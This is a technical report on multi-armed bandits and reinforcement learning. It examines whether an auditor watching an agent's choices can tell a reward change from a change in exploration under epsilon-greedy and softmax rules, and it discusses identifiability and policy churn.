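# How Exploration Rules Differ in Whether They Can Be Mistaken for a Change of Reward

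## Three reasons why an agent's choices change

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try options that do not look best to it, because otherwise it could not find out that one of them is better than it looks. Researchers call such choices exploration, and they call taking whatever looks best right now exploitation. When an agent starts to pick some option more often than before, it may have begun to pursue something new, or it may only be exploring more. An auditor, meaning an observer who tries to infer from an agent's behaviour whether its reward has changed, wants to know which. How well the auditor can tell depends on how the agent explores.

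### The bandit problem

The simplest setting where the difficulty arises is the multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice among options with uncertain rewards. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, which has K options, or "arms", and a fixed number of rounds. In each round the agent picks one arm and receives a reward drawn from that arm's probability distribution, which the agent doesn't know and which stays the same from round to round. The agent sees only the chosen arm's reward, not what the other arms would have given. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay differently. The same problem arises when a news site picks a headline for each visitor and counts clicks, or when a doctor runs a trial of several drugs.

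The reward is the number the agent tries to accumulate. An arm's value is the reward it yields on average, and the agent's value estimate is what it currently expects the arm to yield. This estimate may be very inaccurate early on. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a basic bandit the situation never changes, so a policy is K probabilities that add up to one.

The exploration rule is the procedure that turns value estimates into choices, and most rules have an exploration parameter, a number that sets how much the agent explores. Epsilon-greedy agents pick an arm at random in a set fraction of rounds and the arm with the highest estimated value in the rest. Softmax gives every arm a probability that grows with its estimated value. Entropy-regularised policies maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness. Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for each arm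 from the agent's beliefs and picks the arm with the highest draw. Optimism bonuses raise the estimates of arms the agent knows little about.

A bandit has three arms, A, B and C, with average rewards of 1.0, 0.6 and 0. An auditor watches an agent for 100 rounds and sees it pick A 80 times. A month later, the auditor watches another 100 rounds and sees it pick A only 60 times. Luck alone would seldom produce a drop that large (about three standard errors), so the agent's choice probabilities have probably changed. There are three possible reasons.

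The reward may have changed. Perhaps the agent now cares about something that B provides and A does not, so A is less attractive than before.

An agent's choices may also change because it has learned more about the rewards. Suppose its first few pulls of B gave unusually low rewards, so it estimated B's average reward at 0.1. Later pulls gave normal rewards, and the estimate rose to 0.6. If the agent's rule favours arms with higher estimates, it will now choose B more often, even though its goal hasn't changed.

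The agent may instead be exploring more. Somebody may have turned the exploration parameter up, or the agent may be following a schedule, a planned path for the parameter over time. Schedules usually lower the parameter, so it is more common to see A's share rise, say from 60 to 80. That rise is no easier to interpret, because it could also occur if the agent had learned how good A is or had come to care more about what A provides.

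Many methods for inferring preferences leave out learning and assume an agent that already knows what it likes. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of this assumption in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. They simulated agents choosing among four arms, each of which gave a reward of 1 with some unknown probability and otherwise 0, and had an observer infer those probabilities from five choices. In one condition, the observer modelled the agent as a learner and used the correct learning rule. In the other, the observer assumed that the agent knew the best arm from the start and occasionally chose another by mistake. This assumption gave worse inferences under all five learning rules they tried. Under three of them, including epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling, the observer's final estimate of the probabilities was less accurate than the uniform guess it had started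 from. The sizes of these differences should not carry much weight, because five choices make a very short record. But the direction is expected, because a beginner's choices contain little information about what it will end up preferring, and an observer who assumes expertise treats them as evidence of settled preferences.

The payoffs can also change. Slivkins lists versions of the bandit problem in which rewards drift like a random walk or jump a few times. If machine B starts to drop more coins, an agent that pursues coins will switch to B once it notices. An auditor should classify this as learning, because the agent is still pursuing the same thing in a changed world.

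### How fast a new reward shows

Timing is less helpful than it seems for distinguishing a new reward from learning. Learning might be expected to change an agent's choices gradually, but a new reward can arrive either suddenly or gradually.

*Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) discusses a case of sudden change. Experimenters taught rats that one lever went with sugar juice and another with extremely unpleasant salt water. They then put the rats into a bodily state, new to them, that mimics salt deprivation. The rats went to the salt lever immediately, before they had tasted salt water in the new state. Temporal-difference learning, the standard account of how animals update their value estimates, cannot produce this, because it changes an estimate only after a reward has arrived. It predicts that the rats would keep avoiding the salt lever until they happened to receive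 some salt water, and would then come to choose it only gradually.

Millidge and colleagues' explanation is that the animal stores a separate value for each type of reward and adds them up using weights that reflect its current needs. In the running example, let A's value of 1.0 consist entirely of food and B's value of 0.6 entirely of water, with both weights at 1. If thirst doubles the weight on water, B is immediately worth 1.2, and the agent can prefer it in the next round without any new pulls. An agent that has a model of what its actions lead to can get the same result by planning again with the new reward. An agent that has stored how often it expects to visit each situation can do so by multiplying those expectations by the new payoffs.

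Suppose the same change happens to an agent that keeps only one number per arm, an estimate that it moves a tenth of the way towards each payoff it receives. Its estimate for B starts at 0.6, but each pull of B is now worth 1.2 to it. After eleven pulls of B, the estimate passes 1.0 and overtakes A. This takes about 110 rounds if the agent tries B in ten of every hundred rounds, and twice as long if it explores half as much. An agent that never pulls B never learns that its reward has changed. So when a new reward works through feedback, the agent's choices change only as fast as it learns, which depends on how much it explores.

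An auditor would also see a sudden break if someone increased the exploration parameter overnight. The order of events is more informative than the speed of the change. If the agent's choices change before it could have learned from any new payoff, as the rats' choices did, the auditor can rule out learning, but not a re-valued reward or a change in exploration.

### What counts as a reward change

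The numbers in a reward can change without changing what the agent pursues. If all three arms pay in cents instead of dollars, their values become 100, 60 and 0, and the agent has no reason to do anything differently. To exclude such cases, this report defines a reward change as a change in what the agent is pursuing that alters how the reward ranks policies.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider settings in which actions can also change the agent's situation, or state, and the agent discounts the future by a factor γ below one. (Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward from its behaviour.) They prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way in these settings exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of three operations (Theorem 26).

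**Positive scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number, as in the move from dollars to cents.

**Potential shaping** attaches a number Φ to each state and pays the agent for moving between states according to those numbers. The reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a becomes

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A robot might gain points for each step towards a door and lose them for each step back. Over a whole run, the discounted extra points cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the robot does. A basic bandit has only one state, so every pull earns the same extra amount, and shaping just adds a constant to all arms. For example, arm values of 1.5, 1.1 and 0.5 are equivalent to 1.0, 0.6 and 0.

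**Redistribution over next states** requires more than one state, and it matters when the reward depends on which state an action leads to. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability and gives a reward of 1 in both cases. A reward of 2 for one state and 0 for the other has the same average, and a policy's value depends only on that average. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) introduced this operation in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, and note that it also allows any change to the reward for transitions that never happen.

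In the three-armed example, what matters about the values is which arm is best, which is worst, and where B lies between C and A. B is six tenths of the way from C to A, and scaling all the values or adding a constant to them doesn't change that. Raising B to 0.8 is a reward change even though the order of the arms is still A, B, C, because policies can mix arms. A policy that pulls A 70 percent of the time and C the rest earns 0.7 on average, which is more than always pulling B earns when B is worth 0.6, but less when B is worth 0.8.

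A looser definition that compared only optimal policies would miss changes in how the reward ranks the other policies. For example, if the values of B and C are swapped, an agent that always pulls A keeps pulling it, but it would now choose differently if A stopped working. Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs of rewards, with the same optimal policies but different rankings below the top, exist in every setting except the one with a single state and two actions. These changes are invisible in the behavior of an agent that never explores. Exploratory choices can reveal them, so exploration can provide the auditor with evidence as well as cause confusion.

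The ranking also depends on the environment. Rewards that fit the same behaviour in one environment can predict different behaviour once actions have different consequences, as Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from choices. The problem is especially serious for redistribution, which Skalse and colleagues show leaves the average reward of an action practically unconstrained wherever the new environment's transitions differ from the old. A finding of "no reward change" therefore applies to the environment in which the auditor observed the agent and may not hold in another.

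### The separability test

Rawat and Rust treat identification as an inversion problem. They ask whether only one set of preferences and beliefs could have produced an agent's choice probabilities. Without further restrictions, the answer is no. With three arms, the choice probabilities provide only two free numbers, since the third follows from the other two, but they depend on three values and an exploration parameter. An auditor cannot determine these four unknowns from two numbers, however long they observe the agent.

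A quantity is identifiable under a given model if unlimited observations of a given kind would determine it uniquely. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) gives a version for bandits, in which different parameters must always lead to different choice probabilities, given the agent's history. An auditor needs less than this. They must be able to tell a reward change from a change in exploration, but they don't need to know whether the arms are worth 1.0, 0.6 and 0 or ten times as much. A rule is separable if no change in its exploration parameter produces the same choice probabilities as a reward change.

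To test a rule for this, start with an agent that has a given reward and a given setting of the exploration parameter, and assume its value estimates have caught up with its reward. Then write two lists:

1. All the choice probabilities the agent could show if the reward stayed put and the exploration parameter took any other value.
2. All the choice probabilities it could show if the parameter stayed put and the reward changed in any way that alters the ranking of policies.

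If the lists have nothing in common, the rule is separable. If they overlap, every set of probabilities in the overlap has two explanations, and more data of the same kind will not show which is correct. Suppose that under some rule, A remains the modal action (the one chosen most often) at every setting of the parameter as long as it is the best arm. Then a move to 20 percent A, 60 percent B and 20 percent C is not on the first list, so extra exploration cannot explain it. A move to 60 percent A may be on both lists or only one, which can depend on how the remaining 40 percent divides between B and C.

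How much of this an auditor can do depends on what the auditor can observe. An auditor who sees only the agent's choices faces what Chan and colleagues call the inverse bandit, knowing which arms the agent pulled but not the rewards it received. The auditor then can't rule out any of the three causes of change, because an unlucky run of rewards from A would explain why the agent moved away from A as well as anything else would.

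If the record also contains the outcomes the agent saw, the auditor can work out what a learner with that history should believe. If B's average payoff in the record has stayed at 0.6 and the agent switches to B anyway, learning is a poor explanation. The definition in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* requires a record that includes outcomes, because it compares choice probabilities given the history.

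An auditor has the fullest access when they know the rule itself, including how the agent updates its estimates. Only then can they write out the two lists, which are only as accurate as the assumption that the agent follows that rule. The auditor can know the rule without knowing the current value of its parameter. If a log records that value, they can check directly whether exploration has changed. Without the log, whether they can tell a change in exploration from a change of reward depends on whether the lists overlap.

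## Epsilon-greedy: random choices that ignore the reward

An epsilon-greedy agent picks at random with probability epsilon (ε) in each round, and each of the K arms is then equally likely. The random pick sometimes lands on the arm that already has the highest value estimate, so that arm's total probability is

1 − ε + ε/K,

and every other arm has probability ε/K. With three arms and ε at 0.3, the agent from the running example picks A with probability 0.8 and B and C with probability 0.1 each. The values 1.0, 0.6 and 0 matter only because they put A on top. The agent would choose in exactly the same way if they were 1.0, 0.99 and 0.98.

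### Why the rule is separable

The table gives the choice probabilities after several changes, each starting from ε = 0.3 with A as the best arm.

| What changes | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| ε decays to 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B becomes the best arm | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| ε decays to 0.06 and B becomes the best arm | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| B's value rises from 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

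Changing ε changes the probability of the most likely arm but never which arm that is, so if only ε changes, A stays the most likely, with a probability other than 0.8. A change of reward alone can make another arm the most likely, but the probabilities are still 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, in some order. The two lists from the separability test therefore have nothing in common. Even when ε and the reward change at once, the auditor can identify both changes, as in the fourth row.

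An exception occurs at ε = 1, where the agent picks each of the three arms a third of the time. An agent with ε at 0.3 would do the same if it valued all three arms equally and broke ties at random. This case is narrow, but schedules often start at ε = 1, when the agent's choices contain no information about its reward. For example, Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, trained game-playing agents with an ε that fell from 1.0 to 0.1 over half a million steps.

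The argument also requires that the value estimates don't depend on ε. In a bandit, they don't have to, because pulling A gives the same average reward whatever the agent does next. In a task with several steps, they can. Suppose a safe route gives a reward of 8, and a route along a cliff gives 10 unless the agent falls, which happens with probability ε/3 and gives −50 instead. An agent that takes its own future random steps into account values the cliff route at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 when ε is 0.3, so it prefers the safe route. When ε is 0.06, it values the cliff route at 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 50 = 8.8 and prefers that one, so the mode of its choices changes although the reward is the same. Q-learning avoids this problem because it values each action as if the agent would take the best-looking action at every later step. A Q-learner that has finished learning values the cliff route at 10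 for every ε. An auditor of a multi-step agent therefore needs to know which kind of value the agent estimates.

### Estimating epsilon

The share of choices that go to arms other than the mode is (K − 1) × ε/K. Solving for ε gives an estimator:

ε = K/(K − 1) × (share of non-modal choices).

With three arms, an auditor estimates ε by multiplying the non-modal share by 1.5. A share of 0.2 gives an ε of 0.3, and a share of 0.04 gives 0.06. In 100 rounds at ε = 0.3, the auditor should see about 20 non-modal choices, give or take 4, so the estimate will usually fall between 0.24 and 0.36. That is accurate enough to detect a decay to 0.06. If ε changes during the window, the estimate is of its average. Some programmers draw the random arm only from those that don't look best, in which case the non-modal share is itself the estimate of ε. An auditor who assumes the wrong definition gets an estimate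 that is off by a constant factor but still rises and falls with ε.

To use the estimator, the auditor must know which arm is the most probable, which is hard when ε is large. At ε = 0.9, the three arms are chosen with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the best arm's expected lead over a given rival in number of choices takes about 280 rounds to reach two standard errors.

In the opening example, A's share fell from 80 to 60 choices in 100. If B and C each got 20 of the other 40, a rise of ε to 0.6 explains the change, but a new reward alone does not. If B got 30 and C got 10, no single value of ε fits well. But an agent with ε still at 0.3 would produce about those numbers if it favoured A for the first 71 rounds and B for the last 29. Such a switch may not be apparent from the totals, so the auditor should also look at the order of the choices.

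### Reward changes that leave no trace

The drawback of this clean separation is that many reward changes don't affect the agent's choices. In the last row of the table, B's value rises from 0.6 to 0.8, which counts as a reward change, but the agent behaves as before. Swapping the values of B and C, or raising B to 0.99, would also leave its behavior unchanged. Raising B to 1.01 would move 70 percent of the agent's choices from A to B once its estimates adjusted.

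An epsilon-greedy agent's exploratory choices don't reveal these changes, because the agent explores without regard to the values. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) proves that an observer can sometimes recover a reward up to a constant by watching agents in different environments, provided that the agents' choice probabilities vary with value. The paper notes that this result doesn't cover epsilon-greedy agents, because their policy shows only which action has the highest expected value, not how far behind the others are.

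The difficulty is the same as with an agent that never explores. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it to Kalman, who observed in 1964 that if a controller simply maximises value, we can learn from its actions only that they maximise value, and other actions might do so too. A reward that assigns any positive number to A and zero to B and C would explain the agent's choices in the running example as well as the true values do.

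It may seem that an agent must give away more than this if it learns well, since it has to find out which arms are bad. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, give a simple counterexample for the inverse bandit, where the observer doesn't see the payoffs. The agent follows a rule known as explore-then-commit. Over T rounds, it first pulls arms at random for a number of rounds proportional to T^(2/3), and then always pulls the arm with the highest average so far. With a constant of one, that would be 100 random rounds out of 1,000, or 10,000 out of a million. The agent's regret, meaning the reward it loses compared with always pulling the best arm, also grows only as T^(2/3), so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Yet the random pulls would look the same whatever the arms paid, and the later pulls show only which arm came out on top.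 Guo and colleagues conclude that an observer can estimate rewards only if the agent's choices depend on how large the gaps are. (They have much more success with agents that use optimism bonuses.)

Once its estimates have settled, epsilon-greedy is much like explore-then-commit, except that the random pulls are spread over the whole run instead of made at the start. This lets the agent still notice when an arm has improved, but it doesn't help the auditor learn about the gaps.

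### Checking that the agent follows the rule

All this depends on the agent being epsilon-greedy, which the auditor can partly check. An epsilon-greedy agent should pick all the arms other than its most frequent one equally often. If it picks A most often and B three times as often as C, its deviations from A are not uniformly random. Researchers have used this prediction to test whether the errors of animals and people depend on reward.

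The check needs a lot of data when the agent explores little. An auditor who wants an 80 percent chance of telling an even split between B and C from a 3:1 split, using a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, needs about 29 non-modal choices. With three arms and ε = 0.1, one choice in fifteen is non-modal, so collecting 29 takes about 435 rounds. At ε = 0.3, it takes about 145. Detecting a milder 2:1 split takes about 70 non-modal choices, or over 1,000 rounds at ε = 0.1. An auditor will therefore often have enough data to identify the mode long before they can confirm the rule.

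This check doesn't work with two arms, because only one of them is non-modal. An agent that picks A 80 percent of the time could be epsilon-greedy with ε at 0.4, or its rule could make the probability depend on the gap in value between the arms. Passing the check with three arms doesn't prove that the agent is epsilon-greedy either, because a rule that responds to value may also choose B and C equally often if they are worth the same. The auditor needs non-modal arms that differ in value, preferably by a lot.

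### Random actions that last several steps

The calculation above treats each random choice as an independent draw. Some agents instead hold a random action for several steps, as in the temporally extended form of epsilon-greedy that Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto introduced in 2021. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, explain that the ordinary rule makes the agent dither in tasks such as video games, because the next greedy action probably undoes most of what a single random action achieved.

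Suppose an agent explores with probability 0.1 at each decision and keeps a randomly chosen arm for five rounds, while its other choices last one round. The average decision then lasts 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 rounds, and random choices take up about 36 percent of all rounds. An auditor who applies the estimator round by round will get an ε of about 0.36. This is the correct share of rounds spent exploring, but more than three times the probability that the agent decides to explore.

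The check on the rule is affected more, because five pulls of C in a row can now come from a single draw, and an auditor who counts them as five will overstate the evidence. With that count, an agent whose random choices are perfectly even will fail the test at the 5 percent level nearly four times in ten. The auditor should instead count each stretch of identical non-modal choices once. Collecting 29 stretches still takes 435 decisions, but these now span about 610 rounds.

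Held actions are easy to notice if the auditor looks for them. With independent draws and ε at 0.1, the chance that a pick of C is followed by four more is only about one in 810,000. A longer hold can resemble a temporary change of reward, but an agent whose mode has really moved to C will still deviate from it now and then, which an agent holding a random action won't do until the hold ends.

### When learning moves the mode

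Learning can also change which arm the agent picks most often. Suppose that after an unlucky start the agent estimates A at 0.5 and B at 0.6. With ε at 0.3, it picks B 80 percent of the time until its random pulls of A raise A's estimate above 0.6. The choice probabilities then go from 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 to 0.8, 0.1, 0.1. A reward change that made A the best arm would produce the same probabilities. The separation argument therefore distinguishes a new reward from a change in exploration, but it does not distinguish either one from learning.

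If the auditor has a record of payoffs, they can check whether A's average overtook B's when the mode moved. Without one, they can still judge whether such a late correction is plausible. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, then after 1,000 rounds at ε = 0.3 the agent has pulled each non-modal arm about 100 times and knows its value to within a standard error of 0.1. The gap of 0.4 between A and B is then about four standard errors. At ε = 0.06 the agent has pulled each of these arms only about 20 times, so the standard error is 0.22 and the gap is less than two standard errors. An agent that explores little can therefore stay with the wrong arm for a long time, and an auditor is more likely to mistake its late correction for a change of reward.

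If an agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each payoff, the estimate never settles but keeps fluctuating around the true value with a standard deviation of about 0.23. Two arms whose values are 0.4 apart will therefore occasionally swap places in the agent's ranking. These swaps happen more often when the arms are closer in value, so their frequency gives the auditor some information about the gap that settled choices would not.

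### Policy churn

The problem is much larger in agents that use neural networks. A bandit agent usually changes one estimate per pull, but a network computes its estimates for all situations from the same weights, so training it on a few situations also changes its estimates for others. Even a small change can reverse the order of the two best actions when they are close in value.

In 2022, Schaul and colleagues measured how often this happens and named it policy churn. They studied agents playing Atari video games, mainly with a variant of DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm that estimates the value of each action from the game's screen. DQN agents usually explore by epsilon-greedy. The researchers sampled batches of situations from the agent's memory and found that a single update of the network changed the best-looking action in about 10 percent of them. At that rate, the best-looking action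 in the average situation changes about a million times over a training run of ten million updates. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10 percent of situations, the median guess was 1,000.

Late training is more troubling for an auditor. On the game Pong, the action the agent rated highest still changed in about 5 percent of situations per update after its performance had stopped changing. These changes neither improved performance nor responded to a new reward. Schaul and colleagues suggest that in many situations the choice of action has little effect on the result, so the policy can keep changing without hurting performance.

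They also tested several explanations for churn. It continued when they fixed the agent's training data, and when they trained the agent towards the returns it actually received instead of its own changing estimates. It fell sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear model. In R2D2, a second agent with a different network, optimiser and batch size, the action with the highest estimated value still changed in about 6 percent of situations per update. They concluded that churn needs both noisy updates and a nonlinear model in which each update can affect every situation. Most of the swaps were between actions with different effects, so they were not automatically harmless for an auditor.

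Churn distorts the estimate of ε as well as the reading of the most common action. Schaul and colleagues found that DQN agents often learned well with ε set to zero after a short initial phase, because the constantly changing greedy policy did the exploring. Suppose such an agent rates action A highest on 80 percent of its visits to some situation and B highest on the other 20 percent. If three actions are possible, an auditor would estimate ε at 0.3, although the agent made no random choices. The two less common actions would also fail the test for equal frequency, because churn probably favours actions whose values are close to the best. An epsilon-greedy agent in training can therefore look as if it follows a different rule, one that chooses the second-best action more often than the worst.

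An auditor who can pause training can remove some of this confusion. With the weights fixed, one action has the highest estimated value in each situation (ties aside), and the only remaining variation comes from ε. But a single pause may capture a temporary fluctuation. It would be safer to save the network at several nearby updates in each month and check whether networks from different months differ more than networks from the same month. If two networks one update apart disagree in 5 percent of situations, a 5 percent disagreement between months is not evidence of a new reward.

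The disagreement grows with the number of updates. In simplified Atari games, Tang and Berseth found that the best-looking action had changed in over 20 percent of situations after 20 updates. The figure would be far higher if a different 10 percent of situations changed at each update, so many changes probably reverse themselves or keep occurring in the same situations. If so, a change that persists across many updates and appears in related situations is better evidence of a new reward than many scattered changes, though it could still come from learning.

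### Attempts to reduce churn

Schaul and colleagues tested two ways to reduce churn. One is Advantage Learning, which lowers the estimated values of actions that look worse than the best, so small shifts in the estimates reverse the actions' order less often. The other is to let the agent act from an older copy of the network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames. This removed much of the churn from the agent's behaviour but sometimes hurt performance. When the researchers also set ε to zero, performance collapsed in most games, because the agents needed some source of exploration and churn had been providing it.

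Later researchers have mostly treated churn as an obstacle to learning. Tang and Berseth describe a method by Kapturowski and colleagues from 2023, which adds a second output to the network and trains it to imitate the epsilon-greedy policy, so that the agent's behaviour is less sensitive to small shifts in value. Their own method, CHAIN, takes a second batch of situations at each update and penalises the network for changing its outputs on them:

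penalty = average of (new estimate − previous estimate)².

This greatly reduced how often the best-looking action changed in the simplified Atari games and raised the agents' scores. Agents that don't use epsilon-greedy also churn, and the same idea helped them.

A simpler remedy would be to lower the learning rate, since smaller updates should cause smaller shifts. Tang and Berseth argue that this doesn't solve the problem, but their evidence is mixed. Cutting the rate to a tenth reduced the score of an agent learning to walk in simulation from about 4,059 to 1,314. For the epsilon-greedy agents, halving the rate raised the score in both games tested, from 15 to 19 in Asterix and from 49 to 56 in Freeway. These scores also measure performance rather than churn, so slower learning may still be reasonable for someone who mainly wants a stable agent to audit.

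Churn also tends to get worse when an agent's task changes. In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learn a sequence of tasks, each with a different reward or different dynamics. As the agents moved through the sequence, they gradually lost the ability to learn, and their churn increased. Churn measured before a reward change may therefore be too low a baseline for an auditor to judge what happens afterwards. A version of CHAIN adapted to this setting beat related methods in most of 24 environments. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* addresses the same loss of learning ability with a network that combines a fixed pathway with one that learns.

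*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (Sandhu and Parr, 2026) delays changes to the policy instead. Its method holds the policy the agent is trying to improve fixed while a separate policy gathers data, and updates the fixed policy only once the value estimates have nearly stopped changing. In a small maze of four rooms, the first policy stayed in place until round 30. PPO, a standard algorithm that updates its policy straight away, had unstable value estimates and forgot much of what it had learned around iteration 80. Sandhu and Parr aim to improve learning, but a policy that changes only at a few known moments would also be easier to audit, because the auditor could examine the value estimates behind each change.

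None of these methods ensures that an agent retrained from scratch will behave like its predecessor. In *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), 500 training runs on a single eight-step task with tiny gaps between actions produced 168 different greedy policies. A planner that tolerated value differences of up to 0.03 reduced this to 12. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) makes agents choose more randomly where their value estimates are uncertain, which reduced the differences between runs by up to a factor of 100 across 18 control tasks. Those agents randomise according to value, so the method doesn't carry over directly to epsilon-greedy. If someone has retrained an epsilon-greedy agent between two audits, a change in its most frequent action is weak evidence of a new reward unless the old action was clearly better than the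 next best.

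## Softmax: why temperature and reward scale cannot be told apart

Under softmax, the agent's choices depend on how far apart the arms are in value as well as on which arm is best. The agent picks arm a with probability

p(a) = exp(v(a)/τ) / [sum of exp(v(b)/τ) over all arms b],

where v(a) is the arm's estimated value and τ (tau) is the temperature. At a high temperature the choices are nearly even, and at a temperature close to zero the agent almost always takes the best-looking arm. With values of 1.0, 0.6 and 0 and tau at 0.5, the agent from the running example picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.631, 0.284 and 0.085.

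The sum in the formula is the same for every arm, so it cancels in the ratio of two probabilities:

p(a)/p(b) = exp((v(a) − v(b))/τ).

The logarithm of this ratio is the log-odds of the two arms:

log-odds of a against b = (v(a) − v(b))/τ.

The agent's choices therefore depend only on each gap divided by the temperature. Halving tau or doubling every gap doubles every log-odds. If tau falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the probabilities become 0.876, 0.119 and 0.006. They are the same if tau stays at 0.5 and the rewards are multiplied by 2.5, to 2.5, 1.5 and 0. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which applies the rule to decisions by language models, proves this as a general theorem. An observer who sees only choices cannot tell a drop in temperature from a proportional increase in rewards, no matter how many choices they observe.

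### The ratio of two log-odds

Changing the temperature multiplies all the log-odds by the same number, so their ratios stay the same. In the example, the log-odds of A against B are 0.4/τ and those of A against C are 1.0/τ, so their ratio is 0.4 at every temperature.

| What changes | A | B | C | A against B | A against C | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (τ = 0.5) | 0.631 | 0.284 | 0.085 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 0.4 |
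| τ falls to 0.2 | 0.876 | 0.119 | 0.006 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 0.4 |
| All rewards grow 2.5 times | 0.876 | 0.119 | 0.006 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 0.4 |
| τ rises to 0.7 | 0.554 | 0.313 | 0.133 | 0.57 | 1.43 | 0.4 |
| B's value rises to 0.8 | 0.554 | 0.371 | 0.075 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.2 |

A has the same probability in the last two rows, so an auditor who tracks only A's share can't tell extra exploration from a new reward. The auditor can tell them apart by also checking the split between B and C. If the ratio has changed, a change of temperature alone cannot explain it. (Reversing all three values would also leave the ratio at 0.4, but C would then be the most likely action.) Softmax therefore passes the separability test, because a change of temperature can imitate a rescaling of the reward but not a change in how the reward ranks policies.

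The result depends on knowing which exploration rule the agent uses. If A's share falls from 80 to 60, with 30 choices going to B and 10 to C, no single value of ε fits well, but a softmax agent would choose this way if tau rose from about 0.27 to about 0.57. An even split between B and C fits epsilon-greedy, but softmax can't produce one at any temperature if B is worth more than C.

The check also needs a fair amount of data. With 1,000 rounds at tau = 0.5, the estimated ratio has a standard error of about 0.04. If the auditor has that many rounds both before and after, a fall from 0.4 to 0.2 is about four standard errors. With 100 rounds in each period, the same fall is little more than one standard error. At tau = 0.2, the agent also has a 55 percent chance of never picking C in 100 rounds, in which case the auditor cannot compute log-odds for C.

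The equivalence between temperature and reward scale may not hold until the agent's estimates have settled. A lower temperature takes effect in the next round, whereas larger rewards may affect choices only gradually, as the agent updates its estimates. Suppose all rewards grow 2.5 times and the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each payoff. After about 14 rounds it has pulled A about ten times and B about three, so its estimate is near 1.98 for A but only 0.84 for B. The ratio rises to about 0.57 before returning to 0.4. Fourteen choices by one agent are far too few to show this, but an auditor who could watch many copies of the agent might see it.

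With two arms, there is only one log-odds and therefore no ratio. This matters little if the bandit is the agent's only choice, because every reward that puts A above B ranks the policies in the same way. It matters more if the agent also makes choices that the auditor doesn't see. A's lead over B may have grown relative to the agent's other rewards, and this change would look like a fall in temperature. An auditor who sees several two-way choices can compare the log-odds across them instead, as long as the temperature is the same in all of them.

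With only two arms, the auditor also cannot check that the agent follows softmax. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) shows why the number of actions matters. Suppose that better actions are more probable and that the odds of any two actions depend only on the gap between them. The gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, while the odds of A against C are the product of the other two odds. Only an exponential function turns sums into products, so the rule must be softmax. With two actions there are no other odds to multiply, so any rule in which the odds rise with the gap satisfies both assumptions.

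Because of the same property, adding a fourth arm should leave a softmax agent's odds of choosing A over B unchanged at about 2.2 to 1. If the new arm were a poor one, the odds for an epsilon-greedy agent with ε at 0.3 would rise from 8 to 1 to about 10 to 1. Adding an arm is therefore a practical test for telling the two rules apart, but it is less reliable when the new arm closely resembles an old one, a case where Pitis finds the property hard to justify.

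### When a rescaling matters

An auditor of a single agent usually does not need to know whether its temperature fell or its whole reward was scaled up. The agent ranks policies as before in both cases. Even predicting its future choices among the same kinds of arms requires only the values divided by the temperature, which the auditor can estimate.

This reassurance depends on the temperature being the same everywhere. Suppose the agent faces the same three arms on weekdays and at weekends, but tau is 0.5 on weekdays and 0.2 at weekends. An auditor who assumes a single temperature will conclude that the weekend rewards are 2.5 times as large. This error does more than rescale the rewards, because it implies that the agent would give up 2 units of reward on a weekday to gain 1 at the weekend. The check described above does not detect the error, because the ratio within each situation is still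 0.4.

People's fitted temperatures do seem to vary in this way. In the learning experiment in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, participants' choices fitted a higher temperature when the outcomes were noisier, though not when the outcomes were more volatile. An auditor can allow for this by estimating a separate temperature for each situation, but then loses the ability to compare the stakes between situations. (Tasks with several steps bring a further complication, since the temperature can affect the values themselves.)

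A reward with several parts causes more trouble, because one part can grow while the others stay the same. Suppose all three arms pay only in food, in amounts of 1.0, 0.6 and 0, and the agent also values water, at 1 per unit. If its concern for food grows 2.5 times, its choices among the arms change exactly as if tau had fallen from 0.5 to 0.2. But the agent now values 1 unit of food more than 2 units of water, when it used to value it less. Offered that choice, it would take the food 73 percent of the time after the reward change, but less than 1 percent of the time after the fall in temperature.

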